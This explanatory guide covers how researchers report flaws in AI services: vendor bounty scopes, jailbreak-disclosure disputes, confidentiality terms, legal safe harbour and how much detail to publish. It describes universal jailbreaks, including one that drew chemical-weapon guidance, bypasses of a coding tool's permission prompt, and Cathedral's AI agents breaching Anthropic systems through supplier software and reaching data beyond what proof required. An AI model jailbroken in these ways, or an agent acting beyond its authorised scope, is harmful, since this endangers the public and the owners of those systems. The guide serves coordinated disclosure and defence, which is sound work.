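OpenAI wants researchers to use its security bounty to report any flaw that gives users data or functions beyond their permissions, so SSRF and RCE belong there. That bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The company raised its rewards sharply in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*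 repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. It would have earned $6,500 before the increase and could now earn $51,577 with bonuses, including 15% for a reliable proof of concept. These sums are illustrations, and OpenAI has not said it has paid them.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers AI agents that an outsider's text can hijack, agents that carry out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own site, leaks of proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. A reported flaw must have a clear remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the company will not reward "requests for general product improvements". Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

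Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne and limits it to infrastructure and code. In May 2026, it closed an older disclosure programme and redirected researchers to the bounty, so anyone following an old link may reach a page that no longer accepts reports. Anthropic also warned in May that it was already working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and would probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

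Jailbreaks go to a separate model-safety email address. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic also pays up to $35,000 for one kind, a new universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of prompts) that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply to join the program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone else can submit such a jailbreak through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

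Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* explains that the company gave AI flaws their own programme in 2025, having previously handled them under its rules on product abuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* quotes the requirement that interaction with the AI system be an integral part of the flaw. An SSRF flaw that an attacker can exploit without involving the model would therefore go to the main programme. The distinction matters less because one panel reviews everything and pays the highest amount that either set of rules allows. According to SecurityWeek, the top base reward for an AI flaw is $20,000, for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000.

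Researchers who report to Google's main programme may not be able to withhold details. Google will automatically publish any report submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. The researcher can propose edits and remain anonymous.

Microsoft pays up to $20,000 for SSRF in Copilot, but a poor report of the same critical flaw earns $10,000. The company asks for the identifier of the conversation in which the flaw appeared, which the user can get by typing a short command. Reports of harmful content go through the same portal as security flaws, under the heading "AI derived harm", but do not normally earn a bounty. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software, has a separate programme with similar exclusions.

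| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF or RCE in the vendor's software | Security bounty | Security bounty | Main reward programme | Copilot bounty |
| Prompt injection that harms another user | Safety bounty | Security bounty if code is at fault, otherwise model-safety address | AI programme | Copilot bounty |
| Jailbreak | Occasional private campaigns | Model-safety address, or special programme for biological threats | Feedback tools in the product | Portal, as "AI derived harm" |

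Finders should check the vendor's own page on the day they submit, because channels can close at short notice. Markovic (2026) reported in October, in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, that Google had stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme because invalid reports written by AI had overwhelmed the reviewers.

### Flaws that affect several companies

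An outsider often can't tell which company's model an application uses. Piao and colleagues suggest that application vendors should either forward reports to the model's maker or say whose model they use, so that finders can report to the maker directly. Microsoft does some of this by telling researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

Vendors differ in how they treat faults in third-party software. Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers third-party and open-source components when a fault in them affects the service's security. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*, Microsoft has also extended its bounties to outside code that its other services depend on, and promised to offer an award where none existed. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes more than 300 additional reports and over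 $800,000 in awards to the expansion. Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 when it arranges for a third party to fix a flaw.

If the same flaw exists at several companies, the finder generally has to tell each of them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Anthropic's policy allows researchers to report similar flaws in other organisations' services, but some programmes have secrecy terms that make it unclear whether this is allowed, so a finder should read the terms before submitting anything.

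Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that involved several developers, and reporting one often meant filling in several different forms. To see how much these forms had in common, the team compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. The shortest form, OpenAI's on the platform Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, MITRE's, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's, which is a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

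Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first. A reporter who intends to publish some findings and withhold others should tell the vendor about this plan, even if the reporting form has no field for it.

The team's system, FLARE-AI, replaces the separate forms with one. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form ends the normal process and shows advice on which authorities to contact, because even possessing the material can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can fill up to 30.

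The reporter can download the report without the site storing a copy, or send it to selected developers, security agencies and databases. It is in a format that other organisations' software can read. If the report names a model, the site adds its developer, along with coordinators and incident databases, as recipients. This is convenient for a jailbreak that works on many models. For an unfixed SSRF flaw in one company's servers, the reporter should limit the recipients to those who can help fix it, to reduce the risk of a leak, though it would be simpler to report directly to the vendor.

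Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, and the team clarified confusing terms and added missing options in response. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering information about unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason the system does not store reports centrally.

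### The dispute over jailbreak reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who discover dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. They also found that Google let users flag a bad reply inside the product but gave them no way to describe the method that had produced it.

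They also object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, usually by unpublished standards. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a motive to play down successful attacks. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, but they still dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate part of their argument when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes cannot safely report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to a developer. Anthropic's public form for biological threats had existed since at least March 2026, and its model-safety address takes other jailbreaks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much attention those reports get. The complaint seems justified for companies that offer only a feedback button or an unanswered mailbox.

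Vendors mainly reply that they cannot patch jailbreaks one at a time. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and call for safeguards against large-scale misuse. Google has also said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. On this view, a company that pays for each jailbreak may spend a lot without making its model much safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

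The reply is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a weak reason for refusing to receive them, because a developer can use a report to improve a filter or learn that a technique is spreading without promising a complete fix. Some flaws that involve the model can also be repaired. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that about one in six of more than 140 reports on its generative AI products led to a mitigation, roughly the same rate as in its wider programme. Jailbreaks were outside that programme's scope, so the figure is weak evidence about them.

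Anthropic's conduct also counts against the strongest version of the reply, since the company pays for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats and has recently opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release. Anthropic then set up an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing, and tell other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why this channel is much more open than the one for biological threats. This is only one case, but the order of events is consistent with their explanation.

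One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take jailbreak reports year-round. It would check who the submitters were, grade each report by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo. Developers would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would deal with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which no single vendor has much reason to handle. It would also receive a large number of worthless reports, like those that led Google to close its open-source channel, and the reviewers needed to sort them would be expensive.

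Piao and colleagues more modestly recommend that vendors provide a place to report discrimination, toxic output and misinformation, and track the trends. They do not ask vendors to start paying for these reports. Such problems accounted for 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents the researchers examined, yet only 5% of vendors accepted them as vulnerabilities.

Someone who finds both a jailbreak and an SSRF flaw in the same service may currently be able to report the SSRF flaw to a staffed programme that pays thousands of dollars, but have only a feedback button for the jailbreak. This difference in channels gives them an incentive to report the SSRF flaw privately and post the jailbreak online, even if the jailbreak could do more harm.

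## Confidentiality terms and legal protection

Submitting a report through a bug bounty usually means accepting a contract. The vendor may pay the finder and promises not to sue. The finder agrees to follow the testing rules and to stay silent until the vendor consents to publication. Anyone who plans to publish some findings and withhold others should read the terms before submitting, because they may forbid part of that plan.

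### What a finder agrees to

A bounty authorises tests of only certain systems. OpenAI limits testing to the systems on its list. Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes anything that an outside company owns or runs, even at an address under Anthropic's domain. Google cannot authorise tests of Google-branded sites that its partners operate, and does not authorise tests of applications that customers run on its cloud. It advises finders to look up who registered an address, and to ask if in doubt. A finder testing for server-side request forgery (SSRF) may be unable to check beforehand, because they may not know whose machine the vendor's server will contact until it does so.

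The rules on data mostly require finders to take as little as possible and keep none of it, but some platforms go further. *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a comparison of five bounty platforms by the pseudonymous researcher binreaper, quotes a rule from the French platform YesWeHack. When a programme ends, finders must delete all customer information, including their own reports, so a finder who complied would have nothing left to publish from.

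Secrecy clauses often cover more than technical details. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or any third party without its written permission. A post saying that someone has found remote code execution (RCE) in Claude and will explain it after the fix would break that rule, although it would give attackers almost no useful information. Asking a colleague or a coordinator such as CERT/CC for advice also appears to break it. According to binreaper, the Belgian platform Intigriti forbids disclosing the report's title, the type of vulnerability and the company's name.

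Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounty, also takes ownership of finders' "Testing Results" under its *Standard Disclosure Terms*. Under the same terms, finders earn a reward only if they are the first to report an issue and the report leads to a change in code or configuration. The secrecy rules also cover duplicate and rejected reports, so finders may have to keep quiet about work they were never paid for.

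Vendors can change these terms at any time. Anthropic applies the version in force at the time of the report, so a dated copy is worth saving.

### Publishing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

As of November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules require finders to keep vulnerability details confidential until its security team authorises their release. The team aims to give permission within 90 days of receiving the report, but if it takes longer, the rules still do not let the finder publish without permission.

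In its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) also asks finders to stay silent while it works on a fix, and promises to coordinate a disclosure timeline with them once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. OpenAI will generally not reserve a CVE identifier for server-side issues, so a typical SSRF flaw in ChatGPT would get no entry in the public catalogue. If OpenAI also withheld consent to disclosure, there might be no public record of the flaw.

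In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them to wait for written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. The request is polite ("please do not disclose"), but Anthropic's promise not to sue depends on researchers following the policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic also promised to work quickly with researchers towards "timely and safe disclosure", a promise missing from the 2026 rules.

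Google does not require consent to publish, but it asks for "reasonable advance notice". In November 2026, it confirmed that it has always allowed coordinated disclosure. Under its reward rules, a finder who publishes before Google has had a fair chance to fix the flaw will usually lose the reward, though Google judges each case separately. Google sets a 90-day deadline for other vendors and says on its page about handling vulnerabilities that it "expects to be held to the same standard".

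| | Does the finder need consent? | Is there a deadline? | What does early publication put at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A 90-day target for giving permission | Legal protection, reward and standing on Bugcrowd |
| Anthropic | Yes, in writing, even to mention the flaw | None | Legal protection, reward and standing on HackerOne |
| Google | No, but it asks for notice | It accepts the 90 days it sets for others | Usually the reward |

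Google's rules are the most favourable to a finder who wants to publish, but what counts as reasonable notice is still open to dispute, particularly for a flaw that takes more than 90 days to repair.

### Whether a vendor can impose silence indefinitely

binreaper argues that bounty platforms have given vendors a power that they don't have elsewhere. Independent coordinators such as CERT/CC publish after a set period whatever the vendor does. On most platforms the vendor can refuse for ever, or simply not answer. The vendor also decides whether a report is valid, and the finder cannot withdraw it and start again with an independent coordinator. Vendors pay the platforms, so binreaper sees little reason for a platform to take the finder's side.

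HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, was a partial exception. The version of its guidelines that binreaper examined let a finder publish after 180 days if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline. The current version, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, dates from July 2026 and is narrower. The finder may publish only if the vendor has failed to respond to a formal request for 180 days, despite reminders at least every 30 days, and only if the programme's own policy does not forbid it. A vendor can now end the 180-day period by replying "no". Because finders make these requests about closed reports, the period may never start for a report that the vendor leaves open.

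Anthropic tells researchers to follow HackerOne's guidelines, but HackerOne gives precedence to a programme's own policy. Anthropic's requirement of written confirmation therefore probably overrides HackerOne's 180-day rule. A researcher who wants to rely on that rule should ask Anthropic about it before submitting.

Vendors reply that they normally agree to publication once they have fixed the flaw. OpenAI security staff said this in their public reply to requilence's mistaken warning. Many platforms' rules at least reflect that intention. Bugcrowd recommends that new public programmes use coordinated disclosure by default, under which the vendor commits to letting finders publish agreed information after a fix. However, where the terms are ambiguous, Bugcrowd defaults to nondisclosure.

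Both sides could be right, because binreaper describes what vendors may do and the vendors describe what they usually do. Nobody has published figures on how often vendors refuse, and binreaper asks the platforms to release them. But the vendors' answer covers only flaws that they accept and fix. It does not help a finder whose report stays open for a year or is closed as harmless, even though a vendor that considers a flaw harmless has little reason to keep it secret.

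Vendors reasonably worry that a finder who disagrees with them about a closed report may publish something false. A permanent veto is a severe response, since the vendor can publish a correction. binreaper proposes a maximum of 180 days on every platform, regardless of how the vendor classifies the report. A vendor that normally consents to publication would lose little by accepting this limit, perhaps with an extension for repairs still under way.

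### A paid programme or a direct report

A finder can sometimes avoid a platform's terms by reporting directly to the vendor. The platform Bugcrowd recommends this to anyone who wants to keep the right to publish a flaw outside a bounty's scope. OpenAI accepts encrypted reports of security incidents outside its bounty, but only if the sender attaches no conditions.

Reporting directly to the company has disadvantages. OpenAI's CVE policy mentions rewards only for reports that come through its bounty program. A bounty platform also gives the finder a dated record, a known queue and somewhere to complain. HackerOne instructs finders to ask for an update on the report itself, then escalate if they get no answer within five business days.

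Reporting directly may also weaken the finder's legal position. OpenAI's bounty rules require finders to use Bugcrowd for communication about vulnerabilities, and OpenAI promises legal protection for research that follows those rules. Someone who tests under the bounty and then reports by another route could lose that protection. Before sending anything sensitive, the finder can settle the question by asking the vendor, in a short message without technical details, to confirm that the protection applies.

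The paid programme is usually the better choice for a severe flaw that the finder intends to withhold anyway, provided the programme's terms allow publication at some point. Staying silent until the fix is then little sacrifice, and the staff are more likely to read the report. The direct route suits flaws that the vendor may never fix, such as many jailbreaks, because terms that allow publication only after a fix could block it permanently. A finder with both kinds of flaw can report them separately, so that the platform's terms cover only the SSRF or RCE. HackerOne advises people who intend any form of public disclosure to stay out of private programmes.

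### What safe harbour covers

Testing someone else's computer can be illegal even if the tester means well. Some vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, which declares that they regard research under their rules as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. GitHub's is more detailed than most. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. It also treats research that follows the policy as authorised under named US laws, including the main computer-crime statute.

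Anthropic's promise applies only if the company decides, "in our sole determination", that the finder made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. HackerOne recommends stronger protection, under which the vendor would not judge good faith alone and a later disagreement would not remove protection that once applied. If the two sides cannot agree, HackerOne says they should look to accepted practice in security research. Finders have good reason to prefer that standard because they need the protection when there is a dispute.

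Older safe harbours were written to protect researchers who break into systems, but AI research often doesn't involve breaking in. Someone who gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions may violate the service's terms of use without entering any part of the system closed to customers. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to cover such work, including tests of safety bypasses and unintended outputs. According to HackerOne, companies that adopt it agree to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties make claims over authorised research.

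HackerOne turns on its older Gold Standard Safe Harbor by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version, and a badge on the programme's page shows whether they have. Neither safe harbour widens the list of systems that a finder may test. A finder needs the older protection for an SSRF flaw and the AI version for a jailbreak. OpenAI's bounty rules already extended safe harbour to model-behaviour research that followed its policy, even though such findings earned no reward.

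A vendor can only give permission for what it controls. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, the AI safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The cloud firm that hosts an AI service and the customers whose files the service holds have not promised the finder any protection. If a third party takes legal action, some vendors offer limited help. IBM, for example, promises to make its authorisation known, which could be useful evidence but would not stop the case.

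### Computer-misuse law in the US and the UK

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime, among other things, to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "exceeding" access narrowly, to mean entering areas of a computer that are off limits to the user. An SSRF test that reaches an internal machine is much closer to that description than a jailbreak typed into the tester's own account.

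A vendor cannot grant immunity from prosecution, but its permission still matters a great deal because access that the owner has authorised is generally not a crime under the Act. The law also allows some victims to sue, and a vendor's promise not to do so gives more direct protection because the vendor is giving up its own claim.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, who welcomed the policy but said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a study of whether a chatbot gives biased advice may not count as security research. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the statute, so companies can still sue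 and states can still apply their own laws.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function while intending to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The Act as passed contained no exception for good-faith research. Consent from someone entitled to control access makes the access authorised, so a vendor's written rules are important evidence here too. The knowledge requirement also helps a tester who honestly misread the scope, though planning to rely on that defence would be unwise.

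The British offence can apply if either the person or the computer they access is in the UK, even when the other is abroad. A researcher in London who tests a server in Virginia may therefore have to satisfy both countries' laws, and the Justice Department's policy has no force in a British court. If the vendor's rules do not clearly permit a test, the researcher needs legal advice before running it.

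### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a disagreement between Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral showed that the limits of permission to test can be unclear. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting initiative, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The startup tested Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to get in and failed. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through business software from other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

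Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

According to Inc. Russia, which drew on reporting by the Washington Post, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the consequences for national security. According to the same account, Cathedral stated in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. The accusation about disclosure and Cathedral's statement can both be true, because one concerns what Cathedral told Anthropic and the other how much data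 it accessed. Outsiders would need both companies' logs to check either.

The scope is unclear because suppliers own the software. Anthropic can permit access to its own records in a supplier's product, but it cannot authorise an attack on the supplier, and its 2025 policy excluded third-party systems entirely. Yet its reported complaint was about incomplete disclosure rather than the choice of target. Cathedral notified the makers of the affected software and withheld their names from the public. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Cathedral had permission to test their products before notifying them.

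Cathedral also seems to have exceeded the minimum access that Anthropic allows. It reached transcripts, salaries and messages, when a single internal record would normally be enough to prove a flaw. Cathedral could answer that each system needed its own proof. It appeals to industry practice, and HackerOne recommends that kind of argument for settling disagreements, but Anthropic's rules leave the decision to Anthropic.

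AI agents make such disputes more likely because they can take many steps before anyone reviews them. A finder who uses them should restrict them in advance to authorised systems and keep a complete log, which the finder could also use to answer an accusation of incomplete disclosure. A serious finding does not excuse a breach of the rules. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's conclusions and called the discovery serious, but that does not affect whether Cathedral stayed within its permission.

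### When a deadline becomes a threat

Asking for money in return for silence is extortion, and no safe harbour covers it. OpenAI requires finders to report unconditionally and denies protection to anyone who uses threats to force a response. Anthropic forbids finders to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to try to extort money by threatening to reveal information taken from a computer without authorisation. In the UK, the offence of blackmail covers an unwarranted demand with menaces, and it can apply even if the threatened act, such as publishing a finding, would be lawful by itself.

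Announcing a publication date is accepted practice. Google calls on all researchers to adopt deadlines and invites them to copy its policy word for word. Its research team, Project Zero, still sets fixed deadlines under the new policy covered in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), and vendors cannot obtain a delay. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked finders to include any publication plans in their reports.

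A finder's earlier agreements can change how a vendor or platform treats the announcement of a disclosure date. HackerOne tells finders not to "make threats of disclosure". According to binreaper, Bugcrowd gives three penalty points for a disclosure threat, one short of a suspension. A finder who accepts a consent clause and then names a disclosure date is announcing a breach of that agreement. They may lose their account and their legal protection, but without a demand for money or some other advantage, the announcement is not extortion.

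The wording of a message can show whether the finder is giving notice or making a threat. "I plan to publish on 1 March, and can move the date if you need longer to finish the fix" gives notice and offers more time. "I will publish on 1 March unless you pay me $20,000" is a demand backed by a threat. "I hope we can agree on a fair reward before I publish on 1 March" is ambiguous. The finder may mean only to ask about the advertised bounty, but a vendor's lawyer could easily read it as a polite version of the same threat.

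Finders can avoid that reading by sending the full report before they mention money, and by discussing the bounty and the publication date in separate messages. The date should stay the same whether or not the vendor pays. If the vendor offers a reward on condition of secrecy, as many bounty programs do, the finder may accept or refuse it but should not propose the exchange.

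## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

A finder who publishes the milder flaws in an AI service but withholds server-side request forgery (SSRF) or remote code execution (RCE) has to decide how much to reveal about the withheld flaws. The amount revealed varies widely.

In its account of breaking into Anthropic, the startup Cathedral described the outcome but did not disclose the flaws or name the business software through which its agents got in.

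OpenAI revealed less when it found the flaws itself. In October 2026, it announced that it had helped to fix two critical remote code execution flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had found several other significant vulnerabilities and was working to fix them, without naming the products or types of flaw. The security firm Trail of Bits, a partner in the same project, had earlier reported hundreds of bugs found in the first week and 64 proposed code changes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), and said that many more findings were still going through coordinated disclosure.

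PHP's maintainers revealed much more about a later flaw. Their notice in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) advised users to switch off one optional feature, described the unusual setup in which it could allow RCE, and promised a full advisory with the next release. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the notice to 23 October and the release to 19 November. Users could therefore protect themselves almost four weeks before the release, but attackers also knew during that time which feature to study.

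### A ladder of detail

The facts about a flaw can be put in a rough order, from its existence to a working demonstration. The table shows what readers gain from each additional fact when the flaw is in a hosted AI service and the vendor has not yet fixed it.

| Fact published | What users gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A severe flaw exists somewhere | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
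| Vendor | They can ask the vendor about it | A company to investigate |
| Product | They can stop using it or disconnect their accounts | Less software to search |
| Class of flaw, such as SSRF | A rough idea of the harm, if they know the term | The kind of test to run |
| Component | They can avoid one feature and keep the rest | A short list of things to try |
| Cause | Other vendors can check their own software | Often enough to build an attack |
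| Proof of concept | Experts can confirm the flaw | A working attack, or most of one |

For a company with one main product, naming the vendor also identifies the product. Naming the vulnerability class can narrow down where the flaw is, especially for server-side request forgery (SSRF), because only features that contact an outside address can have that flaw. In AI software, the obvious candidates are image loaders, agents' tools and programs that fetch documents. Anyone with an account could list a chatbot's features of this kind fairly quickly. Attackers can make that list without knowing the class, but if they know it, they also know that their search is likely to succeed.

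"RCE" (remote code execution) narrows the search less, because a program might escape from the code sandbox or enter through file processing or an outdated library. For most users, a plain statement of the effect is more helpful than either label. For example, "An outsider could read other customers' files" describes the risk without pointing to a particular feature.

Severity and dates are separate from the ladder. Users can learn from them how worried to be and how long the vendor has had the report. Neither shows attackers where to look, although a high severity rating gives them more reason to look.

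Advice to users can reveal the vulnerable component even when the finder tries to withhold it, as PHP's notice did. Protective measures can reveal it too. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that when a large network starts filtering out attacks on an undisclosed flaw, outsiders can send requests, see which ones are blocked and infer what the filter targets. Fastly runs such a network and was criticising another provider's early filter. An AI vendor that suddenly switches off one feature gives a similar clue.

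### How little detail an attacker needs

Attackers targeted LMDeploy, an open-source toolkit for running language models, after a flaw in it became public, even though no one had published an exploit. The toolkit could download images for a model to examine, but it did not check whether an image's address led to an internal machine. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) documents in detail the attack on this server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw.

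GitHub published the advisory on its main advisory page at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, then set up a deliberately vulnerable copy of LMDeploy to attract attackers (a honeypot). The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, looking first for cloud credentials and then for databases and other internal services.

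Sysdig knew of no public proof of concept on GitHub or in any major exploit collection at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and parameter, explained the missing check and included some of the vulnerable code. LMDeploy was also fairly obscure, with about a tenth of the GitHub following of the best-known tools of its kind. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 for the flaw, which is high but not critical.

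The 12-hour figure probably overstates the attacker's speed. LMDeploy's developers posted an advisory in their repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig starts counting later because such advisories are hard to search for, but an attacker could have been watching that repository. Sysdig also argues that a language model can turn an advisory this specific into a working exploit. That is plausible, but Sysdig did not show that this attacker used a language model.

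LMDeploy's source code is public, so the attacker could read the named file. Someone attacking ChatGPT or Claude could not, so the file's name would help them little. Naming the feature and the missing check would still help them a great deal, because anyone with an account can try an address in that feature. The LMDeploy case supports withholding the component and the cause of an SSRF flaw, but it does not show whether the word "SSRF" alone would have led to an attack.

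A much vaguer description of the PHP flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, was public before the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* describes a forum post of 20 October that gave the two CVE identifiers, the class of flaw, a severity score and the affected versions. Early the next morning, about 12 hours before the patch, Amazon's honeypots began recording several different exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

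More than the product and the class had leaked by then, so those two details may not have been enough on their own. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which follows the PHP Foundation's account, reports that Calif, a firm that had helped find the flaws, accidentally published a video of a working exploit on the evening of 20 October. Calif deleted it, but copies spread. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that another researcher posted alleged full details, with two proofs of concept. Amazon had also recorded an attempt on 17 October, before the forum post, so somebody may already have known about the flaws.

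### A simple model of discovery

A small calculation helps to compare silence with a hint. Suppose attackers have the same chance, r, of finding the flaw on any given day, and the vendor needs T days to fix it. The chance that they fail on one day is 1 − r, and the chance that they fail on every day until the fix is (1 − r)^T. The chance that they find the flaw in time is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^T.

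The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured r for a flaw in a commercial AI service.

| What the finder publishes | Daily chance r | Days to fix T | Chance of discovery before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 60 | 26% |
| A hint that makes the vendor work twice as fast | 1% | 30 | 26% |
| The same hint, with little effect on the vendor | 1% | 50 | 39% |
| Full details | 50% | 5 | 97% |

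When the daily chance r is small, the risk depends almost entirely on r multiplied by the repair time T. A hint that doubles r must also halve T to keep the risk the same. Publishing full details almost never speeds up the repair enough to offset the higher daily chance. If the daily chance rose to 50%, the vendor would have to finish the repair in about ten hours to bring the risk back down to 26%.

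Whether a hint speeds up the repair depends on what is causing the delay. The PHP repair took about two months. OpenAI said it required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). When the news leaked, the maintainers brought the release forward by one day. Public pressure could not have saved them much more time, because they were already working on the fix. A vendor that has left a report unread for a month could probably move much faster, so a hint is easier to justify in that case.

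The model does not account for severity. A 26% chance that someone finds a way to make a chatbot swear matters less than a 2% chance that someone copies every customer's files. A finder can include severity by multiplying the chance of discovery by the likely harm, though both numbers will be guesses.

It also treats discovery by one attacker as equal to discovery by thousands. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the official announcement. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours after the announcement, and later millions. A vendor that already knows about a flaw can also watch for attempts to use it and cut off the attacker, which makes discovery during a well-managed embargo less damaging.

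Users' ability to protect themselves can outweigh these considerations. If a warning leads most people to disconnect a vulnerable feature, an attacker who discovers the flaw can do less harm, even if the warning makes discovery more likely. That helped to justify PHP's October notice, which gave users a specific setting to change. Customers of a hosted AI service can rarely do as much to protect themselves.

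The daily chance may also change over time, and it may already be high before the finder publishes anything. The Linux kernel's maintainers now assume it is already high for bugs found with AI, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) explains that the maintainers publish the fix and a description and keep only the exploit details private. That rule suits software whose fixes are public anyway, but someone who finds a flaw in a commercial AI service cannot publish a fix for the company's servers.

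### Why finders withhold SSRF and RCE first

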